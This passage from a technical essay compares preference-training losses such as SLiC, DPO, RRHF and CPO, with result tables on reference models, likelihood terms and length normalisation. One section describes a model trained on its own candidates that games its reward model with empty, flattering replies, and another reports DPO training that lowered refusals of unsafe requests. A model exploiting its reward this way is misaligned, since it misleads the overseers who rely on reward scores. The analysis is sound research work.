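Later papers don't always make clear which loss they mean by "SLiC". A hinge loss can compare raw log-probabilities or log-ratios to a reference model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{raw}} &= \max\big(0,\; 1 - \beta\,[\log P(y^+) - \log P(y^-)]\big) \\
L_{\text{ratio}} &= \max\left(0,\; 1 - \beta\left[\log \frac{P(y^+)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{P(y^-)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)
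\end{aligned}
$$

The raw version is the rank loss of SLiC and SLiC-HF, rescaled so that the margin $\delta$ equals $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and A and B at their starting values, its loss is 1.9 if people prefer A and 0.1 if they prefer B. The log-ratio version gives 1 in both cases because it ignores which output starts out more likely.

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give both versions and present the one with log-ratios as their own improvement on SLiC. All six SLiC-HF authors worked on this paper. Tang and colleagues give only the log-ratio version and attribute it to the SLiC-HF paper. Xiao and colleagues likewise describe SLiC as comparing implicit rewards defined by a reference model, as DPO does.

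Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They write DPO, SLiC and several other losses as functions of the raw difference $\log P(y^+) - \log P(y^-)$, and let the function vary from pair to pair. DPO's offset then becomes part of the function. This is correct and convenient for their proofs, but the general formula doesn't show that DPO has an offset and the original SLiC has none. Liu, Liu and Cohan classify SLiC-HF as a method without a reference model, which matches the original papers.

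This difference determines which loss a theoretical result about "SLiC" applies to. For example, Tang and colleagues' theorem linking preference losses to RLHF covers the hinge loss with log-ratios, but not the loss Zhao and colleagues trained with, which contains no reference model.

### The same loss with and without a reference model

Most comparisons of SLiC with DPO change the loss curve and the reference model together. Liu, Zhao and colleagues separated the two by training with the raw hinge loss, the hinge loss with log-ratios, and DPO's loss. They used each with three sources of preference pairs:

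- the human-labelled pairs in the dataset, whose outputs came from other models
- outputs sampled from the SFT model, which an 11-billion-parameter ranking model then labelled
- outputs chosen by rejection sampling, which draws 64 outputs from the SFT model and keeps eight, favouring those with high reward so that they resemble outputs from DPO's target distribution $P^*$; the ranking model labelled these too

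The model in training was a T5 with 770 million parameters. The tasks were summaries of Reddit posts and helpful replies from Anthropic's dialogue data. To test how well the training transferred, the researchers also had models trained on Reddit summaries summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. The main table gives the share of outputs that Google's PaLM 2 judged better than the reference text:

| Source of pairs | Loss | Reddit | Dialogue | CNN/DailyMail |
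|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | Hinge, raw | 60.54% | 15.69% | 33.63% |
| Human-labelled | Hinge, log-ratios | 66.63% | 22.89% | 33.91% |
| Human-labelled | DPO | 67.72% | 24.01% | 37.36% |
| SFT samples | Hinge, raw | 67.34% | 30.66% | 33.21% |
| SFT samples | Hinge, log-ratios | 68.46% | 35.96% | 40.63% |
| SFT samples | DPO | 69.02% | 39.56% | 38.63% |
| Rejection sampling | Hinge, raw | 69.26% | 32.56% | 35.46% |
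| Rejection sampling | Hinge, log-ratios | 70.84% | 38.58% | 42.18% |
| Rejection sampling | DPO | 71.86% | 40.98% | 39.71% |

On average, the reference model improved results more than DPO's logistic loss did. Adding the reference model to the hinge loss improved the result in all nine comparisons, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Replacing the hinge with the logistic loss added another 1.0 point on average, but made two of the three results on CNN/DailyMail worse.

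Two reward models also scored the outputs, with less consistent results. One was the ranking model that had supplied the labels, and the other was a version of PaLM 2 trained on the same human preferences.

| Source of pairs | Loss | Reddit, labelling model | Reddit, second model | Dialogue, labelling model | Dialogue, second model | CNN/DailyMail, labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | Hinge, raw | 86.92% | 79.76% | 35.95% | 27.56% | 64.18% |
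| Human-labelled | Hinge, log-ratios | 83.93% | 76.43% | 49.55% | 37.23% | 60.04% |
| Human-labelled | DPO | 84.35% | 76.09% | 51.63% | 36.13% | 61.31% |
| SFT samples | Hinge, raw | 90.15% | 80.19% | 80.82% | 54.55% | 67.16% |
| SFT samples | Hinge, log-ratios | 88.04% | 76.57% | 82.40% | 56.55% | 61.77% |
| SFT samples | DPO | 88.63% | 78.14% | 85.09% | 58.65% | 62.72% |
| Rejection sampling | Hinge, raw | 93.36% | 84.40% | 82.21% | 55.22% | 71.62% |
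| Rejection sampling | Hinge, log-ratios | 92.80% | 83.45% | 84.44% | 57.75% | 69.82% |
| Rejection sampling | DPO | 92.37% | 82.22% | 86.94% | 59.15% | 69.38% |

On dialogue, both reward models and the judge give higher scores when the loss includes the reference model. On summaries, both reward models give higher scores to the raw hinge loss throughout. Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the Reddit result to exploitation of the reward model, which would fit the idea that a reference model limits such exploitation. Both reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, so their agreement is weak evidence against this explanation. But the judge is a language model with its own biases, and the researchers asked people to rate only models trained with log-ratios, so no human ratings test whether the reference model helps.

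The comparison may also have disadvantaged the raw hinge loss. All the losses used $\beta = 0.05$, which gives a margin of 20. With that margin, the raw loss penalizes the model until the better output is about 485 million times as probable as the worse one, whereas SLiC-HF's margin of 1 requires a factor of only 2.7. The researchers also left out SLiC's likelihood term, but restoring it at various strengths changed the judge's Reddit score by at most half a point.

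Liu, Liu and Cohan ran a similar test with the logistic loss. They removed the reference model from DPO, retuned $\beta$, and trained the Mistral model on the same pairs. They also tried giving the reference model each answer without the prompt.

| Reference model | Best $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2 | Probability correct | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
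| SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |

The model trained without a reference model ranked answers better by probability than DPO did, but the answers it generated were worse and twice as long. With $\beta$ tuned to 100, the logistic curve is practically a hinge with no margin, because the loss is 900 for A and B at the start and almost zero once A leads by 0.1. The tuned loss was therefore very close to RRHF's ranking loss without its length correction.

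Liu, Liu and Cohan also prove that the version without a reference model maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for spreading probability over many outputs. This is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every output, including gibberish, the same probability, so the bonus doesn't favour fluent text as a KL penalty towards an SFT model does.

Whether DPO outperforms a loss without a reference model can depend on tuning. The ORPO paper reported better results for its method, which has no reference model, than for a DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO scored 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2, above ORPO's 14.7. SimPO and CPO also work well without a reference model, but each adds something in its place, so their results don't show that the reference model was unnecessary.

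### When the model writes its own candidates

RRHF's fixed candidates were meant to make a KL penalty unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues tested this by letting the model generate new candidates during training and updating the generator every 32 steps. A reward model scored the candidates as before.

| Training from Alpaca | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| PPO, with KL penalty | −1.03 | 13.84 |
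| RRHF, fixed candidates | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| RRHF, new candidates, no KL penalty | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| RRHF, new candidates, KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.76 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, here GPT-2. The replies were friendly but empty. Whatever the query, they thanked the user, expressed pleasure at having helped and invited further questions. Yet their reward was 0.34, far above the −0.95 average for the best of the fixed candidates for each query.

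The penalty that stopped this had a small coefficient, 0.01. Yuan and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, as PPO does, so the frozen reference model affected how candidates were ranked without changing RRHF's loss. A candidate that the reference model was very unlikely to write scored lower and could no longer win so easily. The resulting reward of −0.86 was better than that of PPO or ordinary RRHF. Yuan and colleagues still recommended fixed candidates for developers with limited resources, because the online version needed a reference model, added a setting to tune and took about 30 hours to train instead of four to six.

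Fixed candidates were not a complete safeguard. When Yuan and colleagues started from LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, RRHF with candidates from diverse beam search raised perplexity from 20.78 to 67.12. With ordinary beam search, perplexity fell to 17.03. The candidates probably caused the difference, since LLaMA's own replies were poor and a more varied set would contain stranger ones.

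### A better model as the reference

Nothing in DPO's formula requires the reference model to be the starting point. Liu, Liu and Cohan replaced it with two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over several values of $\beta$:

| Reference model | Score of the trained Mistral model | Score of the trained Tulu 2 model |
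|---|---|---|
| Its own SFT model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

With a different reference model, the implicit rewards no longer start at zero. If the stronger model already gives the preferred output a lead of 5, the model in training must give it a lead of more than 5 before the implicit rewards favour that output. The stronger model's lead thus acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. The best $\beta$ was also much higher, at 1 instead of 0.01 or 0.02, so these models did best when DPO kept them closer to the reference.

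The stronger reference model helped only if it was related to the model in training. Both Mistral models come from the same base model, while Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2. When Mistral-Instruct was the reference for Tulu 2, every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less produced a degenerate model. Liu, Liu and Cohan suspect that the models' similarity explains the difference, but two pairs of models cannot establish this. The models did not need to share a token vocabulary. Llama 3 splits text differently from Tulu 2, and this did no harm, presumably because DPO needs only the probability of each whole output.

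The practical gain is modest. The Mistral model trained with Mistral-Instruct as its reference performed slightly worse than Mistral-Instruct, which a developer could have used instead.

### How much drift the offset prevents

The offset in DPO's loss restrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss doesn't necessarily keep the model near the reference model, even though it is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. If A's log-probability falls from −24 to −34 and B's from −15 to −45, A becomes about 22,000 times less probable, yet DPO's loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. The probability that A and B lost has gone to other outputs, which don't appear in the loss. PPO would generate some of those outputs and apply its KL penalty to them.

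Xiao and colleagues tracked implicit rewards while DPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward of the preferred outputs fell below zero even as its lead over that of the rejected outputs grew. SLiC's rank loss would allow the same fall, but SLiC's likelihood term or KL penalty on the reference text counteracts it.

Tang and colleagues show where DPO's restraint comes from. With $\rho$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss near the starting point is approximately

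$$0.693 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2\rho^2$$

The middle term pushes the preferred output ahead, and the squared term limits how far ahead it gets. The gradient of a true KL penalty has the same squared form, but averaged over the current model's outputs instead of the dataset's. In Tang and colleagues' runs with a squared loss, the two quantities moved together, but the KL divergence went from roughly 0.3 to 30 while the squared term on the dataset went from roughly 0.03 to 3. A small change on the dataset's outputs could therefore accompany a large change in what the model wrote.

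The offset also applies to whole outputs, so it can't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that a few had changed enormously, more so at small $\beta$. Among frequent tokens, the token that ends an output lost the most probability, and models trained with a small $\beta$ accordingly wrote longer answers. This may explain why quality collapsed abruptly between one value of $\beta$ and the next.

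Pairs with a single label, which DPO treats as certain preferences, give a more fundamental reason for doubt. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if a prompt has only one such pair, the loss is lowest when the worse output has zero probability and the better one has any probability above zero, whatever the reference model. A model that wrote the better output 1% of the time and nonsense the other 99% would minimise the loss as well as any other.

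DPO models stay close to their reference models, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints outside the loss, citing 2025 work by Kong and colleagues on early stopping and weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. The starting point must matter too, since DPO normally begins with an exact copy of the reference model and a few passes over the data move it only a limited distance. On this account, $\beta$ mainly determines how soon the weight of a pair fades as its lead grows, and hence how far the model has moved when training stops.

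Developers supplement the offset with other terms. For example, *RbtAct* (2026), a method for training models to write peer reviews that authors can act on, uses DPO with the frozen SFT model as its reference and adds a likelihood term, with a small weight, on the preferred review comment. SLiC-HF had used a similar term without a reference model.

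## The likelihood term on good text: dropped by DPO and later restored

A ranking term depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of two outputs. It improves when the better output gains probability, but also when both lose probability and the worse one loses more. A likelihood term, $-\lambda \log P(y \mid x)$, depends on the probability of one good text $y$ and gets worse whenever that probability falls. It also continues the token-by-token training that taught the model to write.

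BRIO and SLiC apply the likelihood term to the reference text, SLiC-HF to the reference text or the model's best candidate, and RRHF to the best response. DPO's loss has no such term, so no part of it depends on the preferred output's probability alone. Likelihood training comes before DPO, which normally starts from an SFT model. If there is none, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs.

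### How much the term mattered in BRIO and SLiC

Liu and colleagues trained BRIO on CNN/DailyMail with several weights on the ranking term, keeping the likelihood term's weight at 1:

| Weight of the ranking term | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1000 | 46.83 |

Liu and colleagues explain that a model trained on the ranking term alone can no longer write because the term scores whole sequences, while the model generates one token at a time. A model can rank finished summaries correctly and still assign poor probabilities to the next word, and the likelihood term corrects those probabilities at every step. The best weight on BRIO's ranking term, 100, is so large partly because the term is on a small scale, comparing length-corrected scores with a margin of only 0.001.

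SLiC depended on the likelihood term much less. Zhao and colleagues point out that it kept about 85% of its ROUGE gain without any regularisation. Adding the likelihood term raised ROUGE-1 on XSum from 47.51 to 48.11 but lowered it on RedditTIFU from 30.73 to 29.96. On RedditTIFU, all three ROUGE scores with the KL penalty are identical to those without regularisation, so either the penalty had no effect there or the published table contains a mistake.

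It isn't clear why one model lost the ability to write and the other kept it. The two methods differ in their candidates, margins and length correction, and neither paper isolates the cause. My best guess is that it depends on how far each model moved from its SFT state, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

### How both outputs can lose probability

Candidates A and B from the earlier examples start with log-probabilities of −24 and −15, and people prefer A. Suppose training could have two outcomes. In the first, A rises to −23 and B falls to −17. In the second, A falls to −26 and B to −22, which leaves A about a seventh as probable as at the start.

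| Loss | A −23, B −17 | A −26, B −22 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.554 | 0.474 |
| SLiC's rank loss, $\delta = 1$ | 7 | 5 |
| Rank loss plus likelihood term on A, $\lambda = 1$ | 30 | 31 |

DPO's loss and the plain hinge loss are both lower in the second outcome, although the model has become less likely to write the answer people wanted. Adding the likelihood term with a large enough weight makes the total loss lower in the first outcome instead. A weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ is too small, since the totals are then 18.5 for the first outcome and 18 for the second.

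Razin and colleagues call this fall likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the other outputs that gain the lost probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

Earlier papers had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to the model's limited capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the outputs or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by running DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The preferred word's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every run, and results were similar in models that had skipped the SFT stage. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability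 of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

Their explanation is geometric. At each step, a language model computes a vector for the text so far and multiplies it by a stored vector for each token. A larger product makes the token more probable. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

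Invented two-dimensional vectors can show the effect. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the preference pair requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer outputs, the model's internal vectors also affect how much the preferred output's probability falls. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, called CHES, from these vectors and find that the probability falls more for pairs with higher scores.

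### A safety experiment that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested a case in which displacement could do harm. They had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two replies to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Because both models already refused most of the requests, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

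DPO training on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, when it should have raised both. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out requests. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had shifted probability away from refusals in general.

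Adding a likelihood term prevented the drop, but Razin and colleagues increased refusals more by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores. So the term treats a symptom here, and the cause is pairs whose two responses are nearly alike. They also note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many other projects, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

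### The repairs of 2024

Several groups noticed the falling probabilities at about the same time. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only while the model being trained gives the preferred output a lower probability than the reference model does. In the second outcome above, A has fallen by 2, so the penalty would apply; in the first it would be zero.

CPO goes back to a complete likelihood term. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid the memory and time that DPO spends on a reference model, so they replaced that model with one that gives every output the same probability, which cancels out of the loss. They then required the trained model to stay close to the distribution of the preferred translations, a constraint that reduces to a likelihood term:

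$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(y^+) - \log P(y^-)]\big) - \log P(y^+)$$

This is SLiC-HF's loss with a logistic curve in place of the hinge and the preferred output as the target of the likelihood term. Xu and colleagues avoided using the reference text as the target because, for translations into English, a reference-free quality metric scored the output of their starting model, ALMA-13B, above the human reference in 73% of cases.

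They trained ALMA-13B in three ways and scored the original model and the results with two such metrics, averaged over five languages:

| Training | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Likelihood term only | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
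| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

DPO made the model slightly worse. Removing either term from CPO lowered its scores, and adding the likelihood term to ordinary DPO, while keeping the reference model, improved the results significantly. So DPO seems to have done poorly on this task because it lacked the likelihood term, not because it used a reference model. The two metrics used for scoring had also picked the preferred translations, which would normally make the scores suspect. But people also rated 400 pairs of translations from Chinese, and gave CPO's an average of 5.16 out of 6, against 4.86 for the original model's.

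The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, and trained on about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs with DPO plus a likelihood term on the correct solution, averaged per token. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions, and for the competition problems of MATH. After one round of training, the models answered these percentages of test questions correctly:

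| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Likelihood term only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Likelihood training first, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning on the correct solutions before DPO, which is how Rafailov and colleagues handle a missing SFT model, did not replace the likelihood term, and on GSM8K and MATH it made DPO's result worse. The log-probabilities suggest why the two terms work better together. Likelihood training alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because they share so much text. On GSM8K, DPO alone widened the gap between correct and wrong solutions but made the correct ones less probable. Training with both terms made correct solutions more probable and wrong ones less probable.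 Three further rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy on GSM8K to 81.6%.

### Before the ranking step or beside it

Translation gives a different answer about the order of the steps. Berger and colleagues, who used translators' corrections as preferred outputs, tested every arrangement with the same base model and with IPO as the ranking loss. The scores are from XCOMET-XXL without reference translations:

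| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Likelihood only | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Ranking only | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Both at once | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Likelihood, then ranking | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Likelihood, then both at once | 97.57 | 94.76 |

The base model could already translate into German, so ranking alone worked about as well as imitation. In Russian, the model often translated the instruction instead of the given sentence, and a ranking loss did little to fix that. More than half of the Russian pairs also contained two identical texts, because the translator had changed nothing. Such a pair provides no training signal through a ranking term, but a likelihood term can still train the model on it if the translation is good.

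After training with ranking alone, both the corrections and the original machine translations were less probable. Berger and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of the machine translation also lowers that of the correction. They had seen the opposite effect in likelihood training, which raised both.

Doing the likelihood step first was enough in this experiment but did not help in Pang and colleagues'. The loss may explain some of the difference, since IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches a set size and DPO doesn't. The length of training may also matter. On the Russian data, the likelihood-then-ranking run stopped after two passes because its validation score no longer improved. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

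### Why imitation can limit over-optimisation

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical justification for the likelihood term, which looks like a patch in the papers above. A reward learned from a limited number of comparisons is unreliable for outputs unlike those in the data, so a model trained to maximise it may drift towards outputs that the reward overrates. Liu, Lu and colleagues therefore assume a pessimistic reward, one that fits the comparisons well but gives low values overall, and look for the model that does best under it. Exchanging the order of the optimisations over rewards and models, then applying DPO's change of variables, gives DPO's loss plus a likelihood term.

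They illustrate this with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. As with any single pair, DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, so a model that splits its probability equally between a and c minimizes the loss. Its average reward is 0.5, lower than the reference model's 0.675. With a likelihood term on a, the only model that minimizes the loss is one that always writes a.

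A larger $\beta$ wouldn't solve this, because $\beta$ changes only how strongly each pair pulls on the model, while the likelihood term changes the direction of the pull. However, Liu, Lu and colleagues prove only that, with enough comparisons, the trained model is nearly as good as any model whose outputs the data cover well. If response c had been the best, the same pessimism would have kept the model from finding it. They also report better results than DPO's on standard benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter chat models.

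### A lesson lost, or one that DPO needed less

The restored term seems to owe little to candidate calibration. Xu and colleagues took theirs from a behaviour-cloning regulariser that Hejna and colleagues had used in 2023. Pang and colleagues cite none of BRIO, SLiC, SLiC-HF or RRHF. Liu, Lu and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' 2023 work as a direct preference method, but name only two papers, both from 2024, as having a similar likelihood term. The researchers who restored the term were mostly responding to DPO's failures, apparently without noticing that SLiC-HF had used it in the month DPO appeared.

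DPO was not necessarily wrong to leave the likelihood term out. SLiC had worked well without regularisation, and restoring its likelihood term had hardly changed the results in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' 2023 test. Rafailov and colleagues started from models already fitted to the task, and they tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, where many different wordings are equally good. If a preferred summary loses probability to a close paraphrase, the reader still gets an equally good summary. Solutions to mathematics problems leave less room for variation because one changed number can make them wrong, which is probably why the term matters so much more there.

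Falling probabilities don't always mean worse results. *AIPO* (2024) describes a variant of DPO that kept improving over repeated training rounds while both outputs lost probability. Its developers still added a likelihood term because they worried that rapid changes in the model's outputs might make training unstable.

Short training should help, since displacement takes time to build up. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a toy network with ten possible responses and saw the preferred response gain probability at first and lose it later. They argue that as the rejected response becomes rare, the loss's gradient with respect to that response's probability grows, while the gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability shrinks. This is true of probabilities, but DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite,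 so the argument also needs their observation that the two responses usually share tokens and lose probability together.

Developers of large models have combined the likelihood term with short training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a DPO stage with fewer steps than the SFT stage and a weight of 0.2 on the likelihood term for the preferred output. For A and B, with the per-token average that Pang and colleagues use, the weight would have to exceed about 0.54 to make the first outcome better than the second. A weight of 0.2 slows displacement but does not rule it out.

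Evidence is mixed on whether using a model's own candidates makes the likelihood term unnecessary. In Yan and colleagues' toy network, displacement was mildest when the model already tended to produce both responses. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and the share of its answers that earned full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% with pairs of its own solutions but fell to 26.8% with pairs from other sources. In a 33-billion-parameter model, both kinds of pairs helped, raising the share from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own solutions and to 46.6% with those from other sources.

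But the two most damaging cases both involved the model's own outputs. Pang and colleagues' pairs came almost entirely from the model in training, and plain DPO still scored 11 points lower on GSM8K than DPO with the likelihood term. Razin and colleagues' models wrote both replies in every pair and refused far less after training. When the same models trained on human-labelled replies from various other models, the preferred replies became more likely and refusals did not drop. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term is needed when the outputs come from other models.

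These results also count against an explanation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which attributes DPO's trouble with reasoning to preferred solutions that may be very different from what the model would write. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the model itself had written nearly all of the preferred solutions. Similarity between the preferred and rejected outputs predicts trouble better than their source does, at least in Razin and colleagues' tests.

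By 2026 the term was an established option, though not part of DPO's definition. The same guide shows how to add it in TRL, a widely used training library, by listing a second loss next to DPO's, each with a weight of 1. Lambert gives the combined formula in his textbook and notes that reward models can use the same addition. *RbtAct* is one recent method that uses the term. The term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the log-probability of the preferred output for its ranking term, but it gives developers one more setting to tune.

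## Length normalisation and margins

Each token adds zero or a negative number to an output's log-probability, so long outputs score lower than short ones. If tokens average a log-probability of −0.5, a 50-token answer scores −25 and a 300-token answer scores −150, regardless of quality. A loss that compares these sums therefore starts with the long answer 125 lower than the short one.

### How each method treats length

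BRIO divides the log-probability by $|y|^{\alpha}$. Liu and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ for training. They copied it from the beam-search settings of each model, which gave 2.0 for CNN/DailyMail and the New York Times and 0.6 for XSum. RRHF always divides by the length itself, while SLiC, SLiC-HF and DPO don't divide at all. For candidates A (20 tokens, log-probability −24) and B (10 tokens, −15), the choice decides which one is ahead:

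| Score | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (SLiC, SLiC-HF) | −24 | −15 | B by 9 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ (BRIO on XSum) | −3.98 | −3.77 | B by 0.21 |
| Average per token (RRHF) | −1.2 | −1.5 | A by 0.3 |
| $\alpha = 2$ (BRIO on CNN/DailyMail) | −0.06 | −0.15 | A by 0.09 |

An $\alpha$ of 2 overcorrects. Of two outputs with the same average per token, the longer one gets the higher score.

DPO does not divide by length, but every output starts training with a log-ratio of zero, whatever its length. Changes during training then add up over tokens. Suppose A has 20 tokens and B has 10, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1. A's log-ratio is now 2 and B's is 1, so A leads by 1 although the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two. If people preferred B, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.1 would give B the same lead. Averaging the log-ratios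 over tokens would prevent both leads.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked for this effect in trained models by computing the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability per token. The correlation was 0.59 after DPO and 0.82 after training on summed log-probabilities without a reference model. It was 0.34 after training with their own loss, SimPO, which uses averages per token, and about the same for the SFT model. The reference model therefore removes only some of the length bias.

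### Correcting for length during generation

Beam search chooses among finished candidates of different lengths, so it usually needs a length correction. On CNN/DailyMail, the SFT model that Zhao and colleagues used for SLiC scored 39.37 on ROUGE-1 without the correction and 44.74 with it. The correction hardly mattered after calibration, when the model scored 46.44 without it and 46.49 with it. Averaged over four datasets, the calibrated model improved on the length-corrected SFT model by 3.31% without the correction and 3.42% with it.

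SLiC's use of summed token log-probabilities probably explains why its calibrated models can do without length normalisation at decoding. Whenever a longer candidate was the better one, training had to raise its total above the shorter candidate's, so the model's own probabilities came to include the correction for length. Leaving out length normalisation also avoids the repetition it can cause. On RedditTIFU, it had raised the share of the SFT model's outputs with an immediately repeated phrase from 0.26% to 0.90%.

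However, a model that ranks outputs well without a length correction can still start to write longer ones. SLiC-HF's summaries of Reddit posts grew from about 24 words to 38. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons, length kept increasing, so they had to pick an intermediate version of the model, whose summaries averaged 41 words.

Part of this growth comes from the preferences themselves. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries, with no ranking term, produced summaries of 31 words. The PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues also wrote longer summaries than its SFT model, 33 words against about 25. Among summaries of similar length, raters still preferred SLiC-HF's to the SFT model's, so the extra length was not the only reason they liked them.

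### Do DPO models write more?

Meng and colleagues trained four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with many different losses. Two of them, the "Base" models, had only been through supervised fine-tuning on public chat data. The two "Instruct" models were finished chat models from Mistral and Meta. The table shows how much the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 lengthened:

| Loss | Score | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
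|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | sum | +67% | +25% | +42% | +3% |
| CPO | sum | +100% | +94% | +131% | +13% |
| DPO | log-ratio | +62% | +8% | +46% | −2% |
| RRHF | average | +78% | +15% | +10% | −6% |
| SimPO | average | +104% | +31% | +66% | −5% |

DPO lengthens answers, especially in models that started with short ones. But SimPO lengthened them more than DPO in three of the four cases, despite its length normalisation. Meng and colleagues point out that SimPO's win rates mostly rise when the benchmark corrects for length, so it isn't winning by length alone. That is a fair defence of the quality of the answers, but the table doesn't support the idea that averaging per token keeps them short.

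Another remedy, R-DPO, keeps DPO's sums but requires a smaller lead when the preferred response is longer. In the same experiments, its answers were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's, and its length-corrected win rates ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 above.

### From margins to offsets

The margin also differs between methods. BRIO's grows with the difference in rank, while SLiC uses a fixed one. Yuan and colleagues left it out of RRHF, so a pair stops contributing to the ranking term as soon as the model scores the better response as high as the worse one. DPO doesn't need a margin to keep a pair contributing, because its logistic loss never reaches zero.

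Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put a margin back into DPO. They objected that DPO treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Their loss, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the lead in implicit reward $\hat r$:

$$L_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) - \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

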